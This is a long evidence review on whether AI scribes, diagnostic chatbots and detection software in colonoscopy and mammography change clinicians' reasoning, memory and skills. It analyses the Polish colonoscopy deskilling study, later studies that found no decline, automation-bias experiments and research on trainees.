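A trial in China offers some evidence that doctors don't simply absorb what an AI has written. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or not use it. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations were 29% shorter with patients who had used the chatbot alone than with those who had not used it.

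To look for automation bias, the researchers trained a program on a random subset of 876 clinical notes to tell which came from patients who had used the chatbot. It did no better than chance (P = 0.81). The researchers also compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments separately and found no significant differences. They concluded that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content.

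That conclusion is plausible for this trial, but it doesn't carry over to AI drafts. The researchers showed the report on the patient's phone so that doctors couldn't copy it into their notes. Doctors had to write their own text, whereas an AI scribe's text becomes the note unless the doctor changes it. Many of the notes also had blank fields, which makes any influence harder to detect.

A more basic problem is that nobody planted errors in the reports. If a report suggests the diagnosis that the specialist would have reached anyway, a specialist who defers to it and one who ignores it will write much the same note. This may have happened often, because the doctors' notes agreed with the chatbot on 66–71% of histories, diagnoses and tests, disagreed on 3–6%, and were blank for the rest. Most of the specialists (72) also said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of them named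 its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The trial therefore shows that an AI report can speed up consultations without visibly changing doctors' notes, but it doesn't test what doctors do when the report is wrong.

### Illustration: serious errors per 1,000 signed notes

The UC Davis figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious errors might end up in patients' records. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, that is about 53 in every 1,000 drafts. How many remain after signing depends on the share that doctors miss. The pilot did not measure that share, so the miss rates below are assumptions.

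| Assumed share of serious errors that doctors miss | Signed notes with a serious error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 |
| One third | about 18 |
| Two thirds | about 35 |

The last row uses the miss rate from Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox. At that rate, the 7,545 notes from 31 physicians over two months in the UC Davis pilot would have included roughly 270 with a serious error.

The result could easily be several times too high or too low. The two-thirds miss rate comes from doctors replying to patients they had not just seen. Doctors who have just left the consultation should find it easier to notice an invented diagnosis of diabetes in a draft. Scribes have probably also improved since the summer of 2024.

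However, the count of 53 drafts may be too low, because it includes only those in which physicians noticed a serious error while filling in a form about errors. If they overlooked a third of the drafts with serious errors even then, the true number is about 80 per 1,000, and at a two-thirds miss rate about 53 of those 80 would get through, instead of 35. The volunteers at UC Davis were also early adopters, who may have checked drafts more patiently than doctors who get the tool later.

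A serious error in a signed note may also never harm the patient. The patient with ankle pain may never see the instruction to take aspirin, or a pharmacist may question it. Some of these errors would have occurred without AI. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, the clinicians included slightly more unsupported statements than the model did, though they left out less. To estimate how many errors the scribe adds, researchers would have to audit signed notes from visits with and without it.

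## Theory and interviews: writing the note as part of clinical reasoning

If composing the note helps doctors work out what is wrong with the patient, even an error-free AI draft could deprive them of that help. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that composing the note does help. They call the note a "cognitive artifact" because clinicians who summarize a visit are also deciding what matters and forming and testing hypotheses.

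The idea that writing the note is part of clinical reasoning long predates AI scribes. In 1968, the physician Lawrence Weed introduced the SOAP note, whose four parts are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (findings from the examination and tests), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) says that educators adopted such formats to teach reasoning as well as record-keeping.

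### What an author has to decide

Suppose a 58-year-old man with diabetes tells his doctor that he has been tired for three weeks. He sleeps badly, gets heartburn after spicy food and takes ibuprofen most days for a sore knee. He also mentions that his jaw feels tight when he walks uphill, and that this passes when he stops.

| Step | What the author must decide | What a reviewer can do instead |
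|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the history | Whether the jaw tightness is the main point or a detail | Confirm that he mentioned it |
| Summarizing the problem in a sentence | Whether this is "tiredness and poor sleep" or "jaw tightness on exertion in a man with diabetes" | Confirm that the sentence is true |
| Ranking diagnoses | Whether angina, pain from a heart short of blood, is likelier than acid reflux | Agree that the listed diagnoses are plausible |
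| Justifying the plan | Whether there is enough evidence to rule out bleeding caused by the ibuprofen | Confirm that the plan lists the right tests |

Doctors tend to notice missing information in the last step. To write that there is no sign of bleeding, the doctor has to remember whether the man has had black stools, and may realize that nobody asked him.

Suppose an AI draft summarizes him as a man with diabetes who has had three weeks of tiredness, poor sleep and heartburn, and mentions the jaw tightness six lines down. Every statement is accurate, so a doctor who checks them all against memory will find nothing to correct and can sign the note without deciding whether the man might have heart disease.

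The claim is about what doctors do by default. An author has to choose a summary, while a reviewer only has to find nothing wrong with one. A doctor who reviews carefully would still do all of the author's thinking, and a draft might even remind the doctor of the jaw tightness. The same bland summary could also come from a careless author.

### Writing, memory and summaries

There is little direct evidence that writing helps doctors think. Chen, Leung and Bajra cite a study of essay writing as evidence that people who write with a language model may remember less of the text and be less able to reproduce it. This may not apply to clinical notes, since a doctor could forget a note's wording and still remember the patient.

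In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area in late 2024. Five said they remembered patients less well when they used a scribe. One used to get "a whole picture" of last month's visit within 15 seconds of looking at the note, but couldn't do this with AI notes. The doctor suspected that taking notes had helped with remembering visits, although the format of the AI notes may also have made recall harder.

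The same doctor had also lost a way of checking the visit while it was happening. When typing the note for a patient with a fever, the doctor would sometimes notice that it looked short and work out which questions they hadn't asked. This is the most specific account in these interviews of how writing notes could improve care, and it depends on typing while the patient is still there to answer.

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians reported the opposite effect on memory. They used AI notes to recall details of visits that they would not have written down themselves. Both accounts could be right, because a scribe may improve the record of a visit while weakening the doctor's own memory of it. Neither study tested recall, and 12 of the 17 Toronto physicians had used a scribe for less than six months.

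Research on students' case summaries may also support the idea that writing the note is part of clinical reasoning. Teachers look at whether students describe a case with terms such as "acute" or "on exertion", known as semantic qualifiers. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that treats students' wording as evidence of how they reason. But any link between good summaries and correct diagnoses could arise because a student who has already recognized angina will naturally write a better summary. To show that writing a summary improves the diagnosis, researchers would have to assign some students to write one and others to read one.

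### Drafts that reach their own conclusions

The interviews are better evidence that scribes now do some of the interpreting. In the Gold Coast trial, one clinician told Memon and colleagues that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", and another said it emphasized minor problems. A patient in Toronto mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, describes a worse example in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). Her patient had metastatic cancer but did not believe he had it, and the scribe's draft stated that he had been misdiagnosed.

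Drafts can also leave out a doctor's uncertainty. One of the 30 clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. This fits the edits Guo and colleagues found in 200 notes, where clinicians revised diagnoses and how certain the wording was.

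But the clinicians in these stories could tell that a conclusion wasn't theirs because they had already reached their own, so they had evidently done some reasoning without writing the note. The more worrying case is a doctor who hasn't made up their mind and finds a plausible assessment already written. That doctor would notice no conflict and so would have nothing to report in an interview.

It is hard to know how common this is. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from Reddit forums for clinicians, including one from a user who leaves most AI-drafted assessments and plans unchanged. This user may have straightforward patients or say everything important aloud. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also cite a study in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments would negatively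 affect clinical decisions, but those ratings did not measure what doctors actually decided.

### Drafting the history and drafting the assessment

Clinicians disagree much less about letting AI draft the history than about letting it draft the assessment and plan. The history is mostly what the patient said, so a recording is a good source for it. The assessment is what the doctor thinks, which the recording contains only if the doctor said it aloud.

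One Toronto physician told a patient she had a lump that needed investigation. Afterwards, the physician wrote in the record that the lump was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. The physician explained, "I would never say that to her." A scribe working from the recording could not have included these details.

Voigt (2026) objects that AI scribes generate the assessment and plan, where reasoning takes shape, when they could simply produce a faithful transcript. Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint. Huntington, a doctor piloting a scribe, noticed that it sometimes suggested diagnoses when it should have been summarizing. Their essay, *Clinician as editor*, argues that doctors are turning from authors into editors and need training for the new job, partly because drafts that look finished are hard to resist.

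Many users also think the assessments are worse. Atiku and Olakotan found broad agreement on Reddit that AI handles the history well, but one commenter called its assessments and examination findings "borderline useless". A clinician in psychiatry told Guo and colleagues that the drafted assessments were "severely lacking", because psychiatry involves inferring what patients mean from what they say. *Listening to the note* (Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson, 2026) treats the sections of a note as different genres. Some of the study's 24 Iowa clinicians felt they had lost their "voice", and they described using notes to show expertise and convey sensitive findings as well as to record facts.

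Better drafts would not necessarily solve the problem. Doctors who find the drafted assessment useless have to write their own, which preserves whatever benefit writing has, but they may lose that benefit when the draft is good enough to use.

The two sections aren't fully separate, either, because choosing what belongs in the history already takes judgement. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they often add that the patient doesn't have certain symptoms, since this helps to rule out diagnoses. One found their own diagnosis in the history, written as if the patient had said it. In Toronto, a doctor and a woman with metastatic cancer discussed her weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Neither needed to mention the cancer, so it wasn't in the note. A colleague who read that history could easily misunderstand the weight loss.

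Still, letting AI draft the history while the doctor writes the assessment is a sensible compromise. The scribe at Irvine already allows this, because clinicians can insert each drafted section separately. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* suggests another option, in which the scribe prompts doctors to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in.

### Why the loss may be small

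Much of the text in notes has little to do with reasoning. Clinicians at Irvine described adding details to satisfy insurers, such as how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried before surgery. A Canadian doctor on Reddit said that notes on simple cases there are only a sentence or two, because doctors don't have to write essays for billing. Clinicians also copy text from earlier notes, and a nurse in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* thought scribes would help because doctors' notes sometimes have too much copied text. Doctors probably lose very little if AI takes over this kind of writing.

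Spencer Dorn, a professor of medicine, makes a broader version of this argument in The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?*. He believes writing helped him understand his patients, but points out that electronic records had made notes bloated and illogical before AI arrived. Altschuler and colleagues describe long, detailed patient records from the early 19th century, so Dorn overstates when he says physicians wrote no notes until the early 1900s.

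Doctors also do much of their reasoning before they write anything, which seems to me the best reply to the claim that writing is reasoning. The man with the tight jaw needs to know before he leaves whether to go to hospital, go for tests or go home, so his doctor has to reach at least a provisional view during the visit. Most of the scribes used in Toronto produced the note only afterwards.

It leaves writing the note a smaller role, as a second chance to think about the case. This would matter most when the diagnosis is uncertain, and very little for a simple complaint such as a sore throat.

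A scribe may improve reasoning during the visit. Ten of the 17 Toronto physicians said it helped them listen and engage, and two said they noticed more body language and other nonverbal cues. A doctor who isn't looking at a screen may see that a patient is breathing fast or guarding a painful area. In the Gold Coast survey, 79% of staff said the scribe improved consultations by letting them focus on the patient. But Dorn relays emergency physician Helen Ouyang's worry that doctors who don't have to take notes may put less effort into listening closely and building the patient's story in their minds.

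Speaking can prompt some of the same reasoning as writing. At the end of a visit, several clinicians at Irvine recap it or go through the plan problem by problem so that the scribe captures it. One Toronto physician began explaining the reasoning behind recommendations aloud. A doctor who does this has to choose, rank and justify, much as when writing a note, and the patient can correct mistakes immediately.

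However, doctors may leave their most worrying thoughts out of a spoken recap, and they can't reread it for gaps as they can a written note. Many may not give a recap, because most of the Toronto physicians put natural conversation with the patient ahead of the quality of the note.

Stein points out in *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning* that senior doctors in teaching hospitals have also worked from other people's drafts for decades. Residents take the history, examine the patient and draft the note, and the senior doctor then sees the patient and refines the thinking. This shows that a doctor can reason well without writing the first draft. But the resident has already thought the case through and can answer questions about it, so two people have reasoned about the case, whereas with an AI scribe only one has.

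### How to test the claim

Apparently no study has measured whether clinicians reason differently when they don't write the note themselves. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro call the subject underexplored, and Chen, Leung and Bajra say that evaluations have focused on note quality, productivity, burnout and satisfaction. The closest comparison, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, involved medical students and measured their notes.

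A better study would have doctors see actors playing patients, and randomly assign each consultation to one of four conditions:

- The doctor writes the whole note.
- The doctor edits a complete AI draft.
- The doctor edits an AI-drafted history and writes the assessment and plan.
- The doctor recaps the case aloud, then edits a complete AI draft.

The drafts should be accurate, so that the study measures the effect of authorship and not of errors. Some of the actors playing patients should hold back an important fact unless the doctor asks about it, and doctors should be able to call the patient back before signing the note. The researchers could then count how often doctors realize, while writing, that they missed a question.

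Researchers should also measure reasoning separately from the note, since a doctor could sign an excellent AI assessment without having thought about it. Doctors could rank the likely diagnoses just after the visit and again after signing, without looking at the note, and explain what would change their minds. If doctors who wrote their own notes improved more between the two rankings than those who edited AI drafts, writing would have helped their reasoning beyond what talking with the patient did. A surprise test a month later could measure memory.

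Writing a note also takes longer than editing an AI draft, and the extra time might help regardless of how doctors use it. A study comparing the two should therefore require some of the doctors who edit to spend as long on the case as those who write.

Such a study would need to be fairly large. If 70% of editors and 80% of authors reached the right diagnosis, researchers would need about 290 consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were only five points, they would need about 1,250 in each group. They would need more still if each doctor saw several patients, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar.

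## Before-and-after studies: skill decline in endoscopy and imaging

The best-known evidence that AI can erode clinicians' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancers and for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies analyses the video during the procedure and marks possible polyps, a group of growths that includes adenomas. It doesn't generate text.

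Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling because it already has a standard measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI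 arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The analysis covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

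| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found a cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Advanced adenomas are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so it is somewhat reassuring that the doctors found as many as before. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

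### How certain is the 6-point drop?

The confidence interval can be worked out from the counts. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.0229

The standard error of the 6.0-point difference is 2.29 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, as Budzyń and colleagues report.

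This formula treats the 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If some doctors got much worse and others hardly changed, the result depends heavily on which 19 were studied, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The published subgroups suggest that this happened. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after the AI arrived would have been 26.4%, so they account for about two thirds of the overall drop. It is hard to see why a doctor's sex would matter. The women may have had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived, in which case their rate would probably have fallen anyway.

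The centres also differed a lot:

| Centre | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

A more cautious analysis treats these four changes as the only observations. The average is then a drop of 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.2 to a rise of 1.6. If centres vary this much in how they respond to AI, the results are consistent with no change, although four centres are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

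Budzyń and colleagues accounted for clustering by doctor in a regression that also adjusted for patients' age and sex. They found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). As they describe it, the model allows baseline detection rates to differ between doctors but assumes that AI affects all doctors equally, so it probably still understates the uncertainty.

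### Patients, workload and timing

According to Healthcare in Europe (2025), a comment published alongside the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Other experts have suggested explanations that involve no loss of skill.

One possible explanation for the drop in the detection rate is that the patients changed. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the rate, since men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, each 10-point fall in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by about 2 points, so age alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The regression also adjusted for age, though only by splitting patients at 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences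 between the groups probably remain. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Another explanation is that the doctors were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. But the number rose mostly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The suspension could still have affected the results, because the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas.

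The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though not significantly. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been above 28.4%. A change in patients or working conditions would explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower. Deskilling would also explain it, if doctors had started searching less carefully even with the AI on.

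Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers, that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials usually compare colonoscopies done by the same doctors with and without AI, and using AI may make those doctors worse when they work without it.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period partly because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons. But for the same reason, it is hard to believe that AI eroded those skills so quickly. It seems more likely that the doctors changed their habits, for example by searching less actively or for less time. Zhou notes that the study has no data on how long they inspected the bowel, which might have helped to show whether this happened.

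van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the result but prefer to call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable distinction, but the study offers no evidence that the doctors got better at anything else.

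In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and say that trials now need to determine whether the effect is real. They also agree with a point from Levartovsky and Kopylov about sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also become cancer. The study did not include these lesions in its detection rate. They are harder to see than adenomas, so any loss of skill might affect their detection more, but nobody has tested this.

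### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

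| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies measured different things and six doctors is a small group.

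Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might then disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors never lost the skill, and "deskilling" is the wrong word for what happened in Poland.

However, the Norwegian study may have been a weak test of skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they also gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

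A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI in the same period, yet their detection without AI did not decline over three years. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the AI was installed, and did not change significantly among the others. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, far more doctors than in the Polish study.

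An editorial on the Japanese results, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls them reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. It also says that the decline in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong, because every doctor in that study was experienced. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

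Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favourably. They note that doctors found more high-grade adenomas and cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* gives the figures as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers.

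These percentages are misleading if read as shares of patients. In each group of 2,356 patients, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The percentages fit these numbers only if they are shares of all the growths found. AI helps doctors find many more small growths, which would lower the share that are serious even if doctors missed nothing. Per patient, the two groups had similar rates of high-grade adenomas, but the group without AI had nearly twice the rate of cancers. The researchers attribute the difference in cancers to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors are unlikely to have overlooked many of them because of distracting boxes on the screen.

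The later studies make a large, general loss of skill among endoscopists unlikely, though none repeated the Polish study with a better comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI in random order.

### Dependence among mammogram readers

Experiments with mammograms have found larger effects, but they measured how people work while using AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale for the likelihood of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

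| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected clinicians. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial with language models, the gap reflects both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

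Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers that comes closer to isolating the harm. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found 71% without its help but only 39% with it, and the additional misses are omission errors.

A reader who finds 71% of the cancers without AI still has the skill, although some accounts cite such experiments as evidence of deskilling. Whether doctors depend on AI or have lost a skill affects what a hospital should do, because dependence might disappear as soon as the AI is turned off, while a doctor who has lost a skill would need to practise it again.

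### Trials in which AI raised detection

Readers using AI can miss more of the cancers that AI overlooks and still find more cancers in total. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. Based on the eye-tracking figures, readers would find about 7 of those 10 without AI and 4 with it. They would still find more cancers in total with AI if it helped them find at least 4 more of the other 90.

The largest trial, MASAI, suggests that radiologists who read with AI still look carefully for cancers it misses. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish breast cancer screening to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. If they had become careless about cancers the AI missed, more cancers should have been found between screening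 rounds. The AI group had slightly fewer, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, and the trial established that reading with AI was no worse on this measure.

According to Zhou, an analysis of 44 randomized trials found an adenoma detection rate of 44.7% in colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% in those without it. Individual results vary widely: *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, reported 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it, but ReachMD describes a German trial of 914 patients in which AI made no significant difference. Zhou's hospital at Stanford stopped using AI after a three-month trial found a rate of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it.

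Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, but this would be less of a concern if the comparison group had never used it. A study at American veterans' hospitals, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee's *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (2026), has such a group. It gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected sites and compared them with 97 others. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The difference between those changes is 4.9 points, compared with 8 points in the pooled trials. The trials may have exaggerated the benefit somewhat, but doctors may also have used the devices less consistently in everyday practice.

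A higher detection rate may also overstate the benefit to patients. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

### Does any of this carry over to generative AI?

Spotting a growth on a screen is a perceptual task. The doctor has to look in the right places and recognize a pattern, usually within seconds. Working out a diagnosis or writing a note involves gathering facts, weighing them and putting the result into words. A finding about one kind of task may therefore not apply to the other.

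The best-supported explanation for the Polish result is specific to visual search. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The explanation does not apply to writing notes, which involves no comparable visual search.

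Budzyń and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. This could apply just as well to a doctor who consults a chatbot about every difficult case. But their explanation is an assumption, since the study didn't measure motivation or focus.

Generative AI may also cause more skill loss than endoscopy AI, because it can do more of the doctor's work. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel, and so gets nearly as much practice as before. An ambient scribe writes the entire note, and a chatbot can supply a complete list of diagnoses. A doctor who always uses them may get very little practice at writing notes or thinking of possible diagnoses.

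Skills of that kind might take years to fade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is closer than colonoscopy to the work that language models do, but doctors have used these models for only a few years, so similar skill loss may not have had time to appear.

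Skill loss from generative AI would also be harder to detect. No measure of diagnostic reasoning is as simple as the adenoma detection rate, and hospitals don't routinely record how well doctors reason. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the date determined whether the AI was on, but doctors choose when to use a scribe or a chatbot, so the cases they handle without one may be unusually easy or sensitive. A hospital could avoid this problem by switching off its scribe on randomly chosen days and having experts score the notes from those days against recordings of the visits.

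The Polish study is only weak evidence that language models are deskilling doctors, but it is a reason to measure their unassisted performance before all doctors have used these tools for a decade.

### Protecting skills, or letting some go

Lenharo reports a survey of American health workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In the American Medical Association's survey a few months earlier, 28% of physicians had this fear. The surveys worded their questions differently, which may explain much of the gap, and neither tested anyone's skills.

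Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026) describes in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* how Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinizes AI tools before they reach trainees. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

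The most common proposal is for clinicians to practise without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and auditing clinicians' performance with and without it separately.

Hospitals can check for skill loss by auditing colonoscopies done without AI or by testing doctors in simulations, but both methods have drawbacks. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, switching it off for 100 of every 1,000 patients means that doctors find adenomas in about 8 fewer people. Simulation avoids this harm, but doctors may be more careful in a simulation than at work. An audit would also need about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Few doctors do that many in a few months, so an audit could reveal a decline across a large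 department but would usually miss one in a single doctor.

Some people think hospitals don't need to preserve every skill. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

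Chehade is right that medicine can do without some skills, and typing up a routine history may be one of them. But surgeons needed open surgery less often as surgical techniques improved, whereas doctors who use language models still need to know when a diagnosis is wrong, because hospitals rely on them to catch the model's errors. They will also need to work without the model during a cyberattack or computer failure. A hospital could safely let these skills lapse only if the AI were reliable enough to need no checking and a backup were available whenever it failed.

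## Studies of students and trainees who learn with AI

The endoscopists in the Polish colonoscopy study had practised for decades before they started using AI, so they had already developed their skills. Medical students can now use AI from their first week and may never develop some skills. Educators have written a lot about this risk, but few researchers have trained students with AI and then tested them without it.

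### How a skill might never form

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, explains the risk in terms of cognitive off-loading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Off-loading can help students. If software sorts a long list of blood results, a student has more attention left for what the results mean. It becomes dangerous when students hand over the reasoning itself, such as choosing between diagnoses. Abdulnour and colleagues think this can lead to automation bias, deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces the last three terms to Berzin and Topol. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers about clinical scenarios.

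Ke and colleagues made the fullest argument about never-skilling in a Perspective article in Nature Medicine in June 2026. Quinn (2026) explains in *AI In Dental Education* that they rely on established theories of learning. One is that people remember more when practice takes effort, such as recalling an answer instead of reading it. Another is that people become experts by repeatedly attempting hard tasks and getting feedback.

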